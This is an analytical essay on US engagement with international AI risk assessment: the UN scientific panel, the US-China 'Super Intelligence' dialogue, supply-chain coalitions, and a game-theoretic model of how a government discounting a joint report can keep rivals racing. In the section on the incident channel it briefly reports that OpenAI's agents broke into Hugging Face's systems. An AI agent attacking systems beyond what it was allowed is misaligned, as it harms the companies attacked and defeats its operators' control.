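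Tony Oweke negotiated for the developing countries when governments designed the panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that his side wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, through which they could guide its administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. The richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Governments review drafts and approve summaries for policymakers at the UN's climate and biodiversity bodies, but they have no such power over the AI panel. Its design therefore already protects its text from the Chinese government better than the older bodies protect theirs, and it protects the text from the US government as well.

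Oweke worries more about companies. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, and he doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. Kumar and Palmer are academics, so these four must be citizens of other countries. At least six members therefore have American citizenship or an American employer. By that crude measure, a Chinese official could have better grounds than Lovelace to complain about foreign influence.

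### The selection of the members

Guterres recommended about one in 65 of the more than 2,600 candidates. He called the review of the candidates independent, but the three bodies that carried it out (the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office) all belong to the UN system.

Governments could see the open call, its criteria and the final list, but the resolution did not require Guterres to publish a shortlist, the reviewers' scores or his reasons for preferring one expert to another. He was to weigh expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, geography, gender and levels of technological development, and to give "due consideration" to nominations from governments. With so many criteria, he could have defended almost any list of qualified people, so favouritism would have been hard to prove or disprove.

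Even in its statement of support, the Group of 77 (2026) did not say that the selection had been transparent. The bloc recalled that it had always wanted a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" selection, and it praised Guterres for his efforts at geographical representation. This could be ordinary diplomatic wording, but Lovelace could fairly have quoted the statement.

Her complaint is still a weak reason to reject the panel. The International AI Safety Report, which the United States backed under Biden, has a less open selection process, because Bengio picks its writers himself. The obvious remedy for a secretive selection is to publish more about it, but the UN's summary of the February meeting does not mention any American request for the scores or for a different procedure.

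Britain voted for the panel's members. In February it asked for published procedures, and in June it asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how members had shared the work of drafting with people outside the panel. The co-chairs had by then explained a good deal about their working groups, but neither answers those two questions in the transcript.

Governments share the blame for this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution that did not specify how its rules of procedure would be set. At the climate and biodiversity bodies, a meeting of all member governments decides those rules. The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025. Oweke also points out that the panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. He wrote this in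 June, before the panel rushed out its brief on the Hugging Face incident in time for the General Assembly's meeting of world leaders.

### Can an assessment slow innovation?

A report without legal force can still cost companies money. Legislators can copy its language into a bill, customers can postpone a purchase after reading it, and lawyers may use it in court. Ressa described the July report as "the moment the world stops being able to say it didn't know", and a court might likewise reject a company's claim that it could not have foreseen a harm.

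The Trump administration could hardly object if the panel's findings made AI companies more cautious because they feared lawsuits. That pressure would come from American liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the UN's meeting of world leaders in September that the government would not relieve AI companies of liability for their products, as Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported.

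So far, the clearest restraints on American AI in 2026 have come from the US government and the industry itself, rather than the panel. In June, before the panel had published anything, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development days before the September brief, and the Hindustan Times reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported him within hours. The panel may have added to the pressure, but there is no sign that it delayed a model.

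American exporters might even welcome some of the panel's findings. Its members argue that better access to computing power abroad would open "new markets for suppliers", and most of those suppliers are American. Britain's representative told the Assembly in February that people must trust AI before it can spread widely through public services. If he is right, American companies could sell more of their products if an independent assessment rated them well.

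Salvaggio (2026) also criticizes the panel, but for treating the industry too gently. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives", but it dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also leaves them out, but describes AI systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The panel's definition refers to machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio argues that policies based on this wording will overlook the people who build the systems, and that warnings about AI's terrifying power are free advertising for the companies that sell it.

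Salvaggio is right about the definition but too harsh on the report. In it, the panel states that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". But legislators do borrow definitions, and one who read only the definition would miss this. If the panel has erred in the industry's favour, as Salvaggio believes, it is unlikely to be stifling the industry.

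### What could a leader gain?

A more pragmatic argument for the American vote doesn't depend on any fault in the panel. The United States leads in AI, and its companies know more about the newest models than any committee could learn from published research. A joint assessment mostly helps countries that are behind. Guterres promised that the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", which a country that is ahead has little reason to want.

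The US argument against the panel works better for American companies than for the American government. The July report points out that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and this is as much a problem for the US government as for others. The federal testing center is short of money, so officials there could use a free review of the evidence by 40 outsiders. The panel also doesn't give away American secrets, because its mandate is to summarise existing research, which Chinese scientists can often already read.

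The United States might also gain from what other governments learn. Most countries cannot test the most advanced models. If an American official warned Brazil or India that a new model could break into its banks, officials there would have to decide whether the warning was honest or a way to sell them American security software. That would be easier if they could compare the warning with a report that one of their own scientists had helped write.

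## Has Washington stopped assessing AI risk with others, or changed partners?

Washington has found new partners for talking about AI, but it has not yet assessed the risks with them, at least in public. In September 2026, seven months after voting against the UN panel's members, the United States agreed to discuss the risks of AI with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models. As of late November, neither government appears to have announced a session of the new dialogue or any findings from it. The administration also signed a statement with 34 other countries in the summer of 2026, but it was mostly about AI's economic promise.

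### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, quoted Trump that morning as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is". He claimed that China wanted the same. In the talks, Xi told him that AI "must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. They may have disagreed less than the headline suggests, because in the Chinese account Xi asked for dialogue and did not propose a binding rule.

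The White House released the American version late the next day in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the four sentences on AI in Tulsa Today's reprint, *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026. They also agreed to create a communication channel for SI incidents, and the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

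Xi also spoke of exchanging views on "risks and benefits", so the negotiators had probably agreed on that phrase. Much of the two sides' other wording differs. China kept using "AI" in its account of the September talks and again in November, and it calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The difference in terms matters little, since American agencies use "SI" for what federal law calls AI. But the White House announced a shared vocabulary that China doesn't use in public, which is a reason for caution about anything else that only one side has announced.

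The two governments also disagree about how new the dialogue is. The White House wrote that it had been "established", whereas Xi wanted to "continue" it. Officials had discussed AI a few days earlier, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The White House seems to count them as the first exchange, because it referred to the "next" one.

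Xi's remarks included human control and preventing the misuse of AI, both of which the White House left out of its list. His remarks did not include the incident channel, although Bessent had focused on it in the trade talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, from a Chinese state-media supplement, does list an AI dialogue among eight results that Beijing published. China's foreign ministry also spoke warmly of dialogue with the US, in a comment quoted in the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

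The largest gap is the lack of a clear definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That standard would exclude trivial failures but leave hard cases. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, one American company's software attacked another company's systems. An American official might call this a domestic matter, while a Chinese official might want to know immediately in case the agents' next target was in China.

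The two governments may also mean different things by "risk". In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", probably referring in part to American limits on chip exports. A dialogue on risk suits both men as long as nobody has to rank the risks.

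Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. He had made the same objection to the UN. He evidently did not consider private talks between two governments to be global governance, which helps explain how the administration could reject the UN panel and accept talks with Beijing in the same year.

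### Bessent's speech and the meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He also warned that there should be "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

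The White House had mentioned neither testing nor human judgment in September. Bessent had moved close to Xi's wording on human judgment. His remark about testing is the best evidence so far that the dialogue could lead to some kind of shared assessment.

However, sharing best practices means describing methods, which a government can do without revealing any results. American testers could explain how they check whether a model helps someone break into a bank, and Chinese officials would still not know how well the latest American model did. The exchange could still be useful, because with agreed methods each side could check the other's results on open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If those results held up, each side would have more reason to trust the other's reports on models it cannot examine itself.

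Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination to "guard against safety risks" and to keep AI under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement included this.

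Xinhua did not mention a session of the dialogue, and neither government seems to have announced one by late November, when the White House's deadline was running out. Officials may have met without announcing it, but Chinese state media had reported the September exchange on AI within days. In November, China's Commerce Ministry also announced that the new Board of Trade, which manages tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on the 13th, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments would probably have announced a first formal session on AI too, unless both wanted to keep it quiet.

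Washington may instead count the Shenzhen leaders' meeting as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the public results are Xi's sentence and the military understanding that Bessent reported, and neither contains a finding about what AI systems can do.

### How the dialogue compares with a joint assessment

The table compares the dialogue and its incident channel with the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's reports. The entries for the dialogue are based on the very little that the two governments have published.

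| | SI Dialogue and incident channel | Safety Report and UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence? | Officials from the two governments, under no published duty to share anything in particular | Researchers and companies, mostly through published work |
| Who checks it? | The other government; no outside experts announced | Independent experts from many countries |
| Who sees it? | The two governments, unless they choose to publish | Anyone |
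| How often? | One exchange due by November 2026; no published schedule after that | About once a year, with shorter updates in between |
| What if politics sours? | Either government can stop talking | The experts can continue without a government, as they did without the United States |

The dialogue has two advantages over a public report. Intelligence agencies will never send their evidence to Bengio's team, but a Treasury secretary could share some of it with his Chinese counterpart. The dialogue could also deliver an alert within hours. The UN panel took until 21 September to publish its brief on the Hugging Face incident, which was far too slow to help anyone defending a network, though quick for a committee of 40.

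The dialogue's main weakness is that Beijing could not independently verify an American warning about an unreleased model. Readers of the Safety Report can at least look up the studies it cites and see when a claim depends on a company's own data.

A private warning also leaves out other countries. A misbehaving agent could attack Kenya or Indonesia next, and neither would learn anything from a conversation between Bessent and his counterpart. The two governments might reasonably reply that the problem is theirs to handle, since their countries have most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters.

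The dialogue has already survived one dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi still held a friendly meeting three days later. But the dialogue seems to depend heavily on the two men. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as they were in charge "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the improved relations. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

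Joint assessments have political weaknesses of their own. The UN panel has a three-year mandate, but the Global Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more. Participants at a July forum pointed out this imbalance, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. If governments let the Dialogue lapse, the scientists could still publish, but they would lose the audience appointed to hear them.

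### Pax Silica and the other American partnerships

The Trump administration has put more visible effort into a coalition on supply chains. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths, which are metals used in many electronics. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24.

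At the same summit, the United States and 34 other nations signed a separate text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Tanner and colleagues describe it as "aligning on a pro-growth approach to AI". Its name and message resemble those of the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which Jacob Helberg of the State Department was promoting that month as an alternative to global rules.

Pax Silica does address the risk that an adversary could cut off the materials and chips AI depends on. To reduce that risk, the State Department in July offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three planned agreements. The money would help build a system that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. A partner could use Pax Silica to check that a shipment of chips was genuine, but not to find out whether the model that would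 run on them was dangerous. Nothing in the account by Tanner and colleagues suggests that the partners test models together or review evidence about what models can do.

A government can belong to Pax Silica and still want a joint assessment of AI risk. The EU joined in June. Less than two weeks later, at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the UN panel's first report was received, the EU's representative called for scientific evidence that governments could trust as independent and cautioned them against competing to have the weakest rules. The United States also took part, but its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House technology office, talked mainly about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

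American officials discussed AI with the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, at a summit in France that June. France had invited the heads of several AI companies, and the subjects included supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, which would suit a group of allies well. But the leaders' final texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, whose framework for reporting on AI the group had updated a month before. Allies could still use the G7 to share evidence, though its leaders did little to develop that role in 2026.

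### China's two tracks

China, by contrast, has supported the UN's work while building an organisation of its own. It has experts on both the UN panel and the Safety Report's advisory panel.

The other track is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the APEC summit, whose leaders' meeting the United States skipped. At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials plan to base it in Shanghai and describe it as a way for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation, but they themselves see an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

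Assessing risk does not seem to be the organisation's main purpose either. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency published examples of AI in use in more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas. One of the eight is "security governance", alongside computing power and open ecosystems. If the new organisation follows this plan, its members will get help using AI before they get a shared assessment of its risks.

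Many governments may prefer that. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups chose safety. China's offer matches what governments asked for, and the American promise of growth does too, in a different way.

A less prominent Chinese proposal comes closer to a joint assessment. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. American testers who took part could openly compare their methods with Chinese ones, but they are unlikely to join, given Lutnick's instruction to secure American dominance of standards.

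China may also support joint work partly because Washington's absence makes China's position look better. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis of the leaders' May summit in Beijing, describes AI diplomacy as becoming more pragmatic, which would be consistent with that motive. Whatever its reasons, China has kept its experts involved in both assessments, so they can correct drafts and report home on the arguments behind them.

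### What the administration did at home

Domestically, the administration wants to learn what the most advanced models can do, but largely in private. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It sets up a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models" and a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before release. It explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. The order also directs the Treasury to create a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

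Tanner and colleagues noted that the order does not directly mention testing. Officials get up to 30 days of access to a model, but the only stated purpose is to decide whether it counts as a covered model. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency take the lead, while NIST, which houses the testing center, is only consulted. It was unclear whether the center could use the access for its own evaluations.

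Bessent has led the American side of the talks on an incident channel, and his department also has a leading role in the government's early access to new models. He could therefore be well placed to tell Beijing something it does not know. But the process is classified, so he can share little from it, and the people with the most experience of testing report to another department.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that replaced one of Biden's. Its aims include "assurance" and "accountability", and it orders the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. It also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. The administration evidently accepts that AI can fail in ways that matter for the military, but wants the government rather than the developer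 to decide which uses are too dangerous.

In the autumn Trump turned to technology companies. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Five days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The accord could produce useful evidence if the auditors examine what models do as well as whether companies follow their own procedures, but it gives foreign governments no right to see the results. The Force is also less likely to publish much with an intelligence chief in charge.

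Trump's own tone changed somewhat. In September he had resisted adding guardrails in the talks with Xi because he wanted to preserve America's lead. At the APEC summit in November he called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements", VOA reported. "We have to watch it. We have to be careful," he added. In the same period he repeated his opposition to any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. He thus publicly accepted that AI carries risks, but he did not name one or say what evidence had persuaded him. Believing that AI needs watching gives him more reason to fund monitoring of it.

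### Has assessment moved, or has diplomacy replaced it?

On one reading, the United States has moved its work on AI risk from large multilateral bodies to a bilateral channel with China, the only other country with comparable systems. This would make some sense, since a government that distrusts the UN might still want to compare evidence with China. Bessent singled out the testing of models before release, and his department's early access would give him evidence to compare.

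If that is what Washington is doing, the two sides should eventually exchange test results or agree on a finding. So far they have announced that they will exchange views and tell each other about incidents, and Bessent expects them to share methods. Officials could do all of this and still disagree about whether current models can help an amateur build a biological weapon. Neither government has announced a role for scientists, who would have to compare the results.

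The other reading, diplomacy without assessment, therefore fits the public record better. Trump and Xi want to avoid a crisis and show that their relationship works, and AI lets both appear responsible without giving up much. Such diplomacy still has value, because an alert that stops one government from mistaking an accident for an attack could prevent a war, even if the two governments never agree on a report.

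The evidence for this reading is still weak, because the dialogue was only two months old in November. Bengio's team needed six months after Bletchley to publish an interim report, and the UN panel's first report came ten months after the resolution that created it. Two governments that distrust each other would probably not work faster. Officials may also have already exchanged more than they have announced.

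"Without assessment" also describes the dialogue better than it describes the United States. Washington still examines advanced models at home and has resumed cooperation with British testers. It has given up much of the public, shared work, and none of the new arrangements replaces it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Agreeing there on a definition of an incident would be a modest result, but it would require officials to decide together which kinds of AI failure are serious enough to report.

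## Can two rivals share a baseline if one of them discounts it?

Two rivals can reach the same view of AI's dangers even if one discounts the joint assessments, because it may learn the same things from its own tests. But a shared baseline also requires each government to know that the other accepts the findings. If one government publicly rejects an assessment, its rival can't be sure what it believes, and this uncertainty can be enough to keep both racing when both would rather stop.

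### Why information helps rivals cooperate

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Keohane set out to explain why purely self-interested governments build international institutions. He borrowed an example about used cars from the economist George Akerlof. The seller knows whether a car is defective and the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer less than a good car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. A dealer with a reputation to protect can still make some of those sales, because buyers believe what the dealer tells them.

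Governments have a similar problem when they negotiate, since each knows its own plans better than the other does, and each fears that the other will exploit that advantage. Keohane argued that institutions help mainly by reducing this difference in information. Their staff can give every member the same unbiased information, and officials who meet regularly learn what their counterparts are likely to do. This requires some common interest, though not goodwill, and for AI that interest is presumably in avoiding a disaster that would hurt both countries.

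Keohane also thought that secrecy hurt governments. If foreigners can't see how a government makes decisions, they can't tell how committed it is, so they discount the value of any agreement with it. American officials complained that their government leaked "like a sieve", but he thought openness gave governments advantages that closed ones lacked. By this reasoning, the United States became a less convincing negotiating partner when its testing center stopped publishing results.

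He also argues that weak countries are more eager than strong ones to share research, because they have much to gain and little to give, and that the effort fails without the strong countries. This argument fits the United States well. The 2026 Safety Report is a partial exception, because American companies supplied evidence without their government's backing.

### The realist reply

Realists, who see world politics mainly as a competition for power, doubt that governments will believe such information. As Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) summarise the argument in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, policymakers assume that other governments produce information to manipulate them, so they treat an international assessment as another tool of the powerful. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, claimed more broadly that institutions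 have "minimal influence on state behavior".

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, used realists' own premises to argue that institutions can be valuable sources of information. Realists think a state must assume the worst about its rivals because it can't be sure of their intentions. But a state that always plans for the worst gives up a lot to avoid disasters that may be unlikely, so it should value anything that reduces its uncertainty. Realists have always valued spies for this reason, and Keohane and Martin saw no reason to treat an institution's information differently if it is useful.

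Their reply doesn't remove the suspicion that a rival has shaped the information. A wary American official could accept the whole reply and still not want to learn about AI from a panel with two Chinese members. The suspicion is most reasonable when a finding would persuade readers to slow down, because a rival that kept going could then take the lead.

The suspicion should count for less when the official can check the finding, as with open-weight models. A biased source is also worth hearing when it reports something against its own interests. For example, China had asked the UN panel to encourage open models, so an American who suspects Chinese influence on the panel has little reason to suspect it in the panel's warning about those models.

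### When do governments listen to an assessment?

Clark, Mitchell and Cash worked with a team that compared environmental assessments, on subjects from acid rain to biodiversity, to find out why some had much more influence than others. They concluded that people use an assessment only if they find it credible, legitimate and relevant to their decisions. An assessment is credible if its data and methods are convincing, and legitimate if the process was fair and took account of the concerns of those affected. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) likewise found that scientific advice is more likely to be effective when the people organising it improve all three qualities together.

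This evidence is limited because Clark and colleagues meant to develop ideas for others to test, and because they studied the environment, where the rivalry between great powers is less intense than in AI. They also thought an assessment could meet all three conditions and still have no influence.

Readers judge an assessment's relevance, credibility and legitimacy for themselves, so it can persuade one government but not another. One member of the team, Frank Biermann, studied why global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. Bengio's team can't make a report legitimate in Washington just by writing it well.

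The Trump administration's public objections have been mainly about legitimacy. Lovelace complained about the UN's mandate and the way it chose the panel's members. Kratsios came closer to questioning credibility when he called some risks "speculative", but he didn't criticise any particular data or method. Better evidence, such as another round of hacking tests, may therefore do little to change the American position.

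Involving governments in an assessment can make it more legitimate but also slower, and therefore less useful. At the UN's climate and biodiversity bodies, governments help define the questions and approve the summaries, so each can see what the others have accepted. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a full cycle takes six to seven years at the climate body and three at the biodiversity body. An assessment of AI models that took even three years would be out of date before it was published. The UN's AI panel avoids this delay by working without government approval, but that means no government has to reveal which findings it accepts.

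Clark and colleagues found that assessments had influence mostly through the process, in which scientists and officials argued with each other and learned what the others thought, and that the published report was seldom the most important part. A government that leaves therefore loses these exchanges as well as its listing as a contributor. American officials apparently had some of this benefit before the 2026 edition, since they commented on drafts.

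### Private agreement and common knowledge

Washington and Beijing could both believe that AI can break into a power company's network without either knowing that the other believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose teacher will be late. Every student knows this, but each may think that she is the only one. Once a student mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Her remark changes what the students can expect of one another, even though it tells them nothing new about the teacher.

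A shared baseline is weaker than common knowledge. It requires only that each government know that the other accepts the findings, not that each also know that the other knows this, and so on. In theory, these further levels of knowledge can matter a great deal, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed with a puzzle about e-mail.

In the encyclopedia's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat where their favourite chef is cooking, but only Lizzi knows whether that is restaurant A or restaurant B. Anyone who goes to B alone ends up worse off, so A is the safe choice. If the chef is at B, Lizzi e-mails Joanna, Joanna's computer automatically confirms, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message gets lost. Each message adds another level of "she knows that I know". Rubinstein proved that two perfectly rational friends would both still go to A, however many messages arrive.

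Real friends would surely go to B after two or three confirmations. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) attributes the models' different prediction to their assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Without this assumption, the players can coordinate after a few messages.

Two other theorists, Monderer and Samet, replaced certainty with probability. For example, each person might think it at least 90% likely that the chef is at B, at least 90% likely that the other thinks so, and so on. They showed that this weaker condition, which is about the most governments can hope for, can support coordination in some versions of the game if the percentage is high enough.

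Common knowledge doesn't have to be public. In a model by Michael Chwe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three people who all talk to one another can have it among themselves while outsiders remain ignorant. Two governments could create it in a closed meeting, so they could use the SI Dialogue to reveal to each other beliefs that neither wants to announce.

### An illustrative example

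A simple game shows how discounting can prevent cooperation. The numbers are only an illustration and don't estimate the real danger.

Two states each decide whether to race to build more powerful AI or to hold back. A state that races gains 1, whatever the other does. If either races, there is a probability *q* of a disaster in which each loses 3. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each gets 0.

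If a state is sure that its rival will hold back, it gets 0 by holding back too and 1 − 3*q* on average by racing, so holding back is better only when *q* is above 1/3. If the rival races, the danger exists whatever the state does. Holding back then gives −3*q* on average and racing gives 1 − 3*q*, so racing is always better by 1, even when disaster is certain.

Both states start with *q* = 0.2. Racing is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so both race.

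Then a joint assessment comes out with evidence that should multiply the odds of disaster by four. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, so a state that fully trusts the report moves to odds of 4 to 4, or *q* = 0.5. The other state doubts the report and raises the multiplier to the power of 0.25, where 1 would mean full trust and 0 would mean ignoring the report. Four to the power of 0.25 is about 1.41, so the doubter moves only to odds of 1.41 to 4, or about *q* = 0.26.

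The table gives the average result that a state expects from each choice.

| Believed chance of disaster | Race, whatever the other does | Hold back, and the other does too | Hold back while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, before the report | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.26, the doubter | 0.22 | 0 | −0.78 |
| 0.5, full trust | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The state that doubts the report still expects to gain from racing, so it races. The state that trusts the report would much prefer that both hold back, but if it understands what its rival believes, it will expect the rival to race and will race too. The report then changes neither state's behavior, even though one of them believes it.

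A government can have serious reservations about an assessment and still learn enough from it to change its mind. Any power above 0.5 takes the doubter past 1/3, beyond which it would rather hold back if it were certain that the other would too.

But the trusting state is not certain what the other will do. At *q* = 0.5, it loses 1.5 if it holds back and the other races, and 0.5 if it races, whatever the other does. Holding back is better only if it is more than 2/3 sure that the other will hold back too. In general, the required confidence is 1/(3*q*). At *q* = 0.4 this is about 83%, so a moderately worried state needs more assurance about its rival than a very worried one.

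Even if both states fully trusted the report and had common knowledge of this, they could still end up racing. Each would race if it expected the other to, and racing is the cautious choice because its result doesn't depend on what the other state does. Keohane and Martin argue that institutions can help by making one cooperative outcome stand out, so that everyone expects it. An assessment that makes no recommendations can't do much to make an outcome stand out, but a summit held soon after its publication could.

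### When the doubter privately agrees

Suppose the doubter rejects the report in public but runs its own tests, which bring it to *q* = 0.5. The two states now believe the same thing, and both would prefer that neither raced.

The trusting state can see only the public rejection. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance the rejection is sincere. A sincere doubter would race, so the trusting state can be at most 50% confident that the other will hold back. That is below the 2/3 it needs to hold back itself, so it races. The doubter can work this out, so it races too. Each then expects to lose 0.5 in a race that neither wants.

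Stealing the test results helps only if the doubter learns that its rival has them. The theft tells the trusting state that the doubter agrees with it. But if the doubter doesn't know about the theft, it still expects the other state to race and so races itself, and the trusting state can work that out.

Another way out is for the doubter, the state that rejected the report, to visibly hold back first. It is better placed to do this because it knows more than its rival does. The trusting state endorsed the report, which gives the doubter some reason to think that state is worried. If the trusting state sees the doubter hold back, it does better by holding back too, since it gets 0 instead of −0.5. This works only if the trusting state can check that the pause is real, and it is hard to see from abroad whether a company has stopped training a model.

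### Ignoring, not endorsing and disputing

A government might "discount" an assessment by never reading it, by reading it but declining to endorse it, or by disputing its findings. The table sets out what each would mean in the example and which facts would help to identify it.

| | What the government may privately believe | What its rival sees | Facts that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | *q* stays at 0.2, unless other evidence changes it | Silence | Nobody commented on drafts or briefed senior officials, and no later decision drew on the findings |
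| Not endorsing | Anything, including *q* = 0.5 | A missing name | Officials studied the findings and acted on similar evidence, and internal documents give political reasons for staying out |
| Disputing findings | About *q* = 0.26 if sincere, possibly 0.5 if not | A public disagreement | Officials name a finding and offer contrary evidence, and their unpublished tests match what they say |

A government that ignores the report privately discounts it completely, giving it a power of 0. Bengio's team could respond by making the findings more relevant to the decisions officials face. Such a government may also reach the same conclusions later from its own tests.

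A country can decline to endorse a report without privately discounting its findings, but the harm comes from its rival inferring that it does. The rival should not read too much into a missing name, though a country that backed the previous edition and then withdrew sends a stronger signal than one that never joined.

A government that disputes a finding can do the most good by being specific, because its rival can't test a vague complaint that the risks are speculative. Suppose the doubter distrusts the report because the developers supplied the data, and proposes that both states test an open-weight model. If the result holds up, the doubter has reason to move towards 0.5, and its rival can see why. If it doesn't, the trusting state may come down to 0.26. The two would then share a baseline and both would race, now for the same reason.

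The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 report, which suggests that it didn't simply ignore the report. The government also runs its own tests for similar dangers, so it more likely declined to endorse the report than disbelieved it. Kratsios came closest to disputing a finding when he dismissed existential risks. The text of the comments and the testing center's unpublished results would be very useful evidence. If the test results matched the report on cyberattacks while officials called the same risks speculative, the discounting would be mostly for show.

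Actions can be better evidence of what a government believes than statements, especially when those actions involve sacrifice. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models suggests that US officials took the danger of AI hacking seriously. But a Chinese official could easily read it differently, because a state trying to win a race might also keep foreigners away from its most capable models.

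### What the example leaves out

The example is too pessimistic in having the two states choose only once. Real governments choose repeatedly and can change course if a rival cheats, which Keohane explains makes cooperation much easier among selfish players who value the future. But if the first country to build a much better system gained a lasting lead, the other might have no later chance to retaliate.

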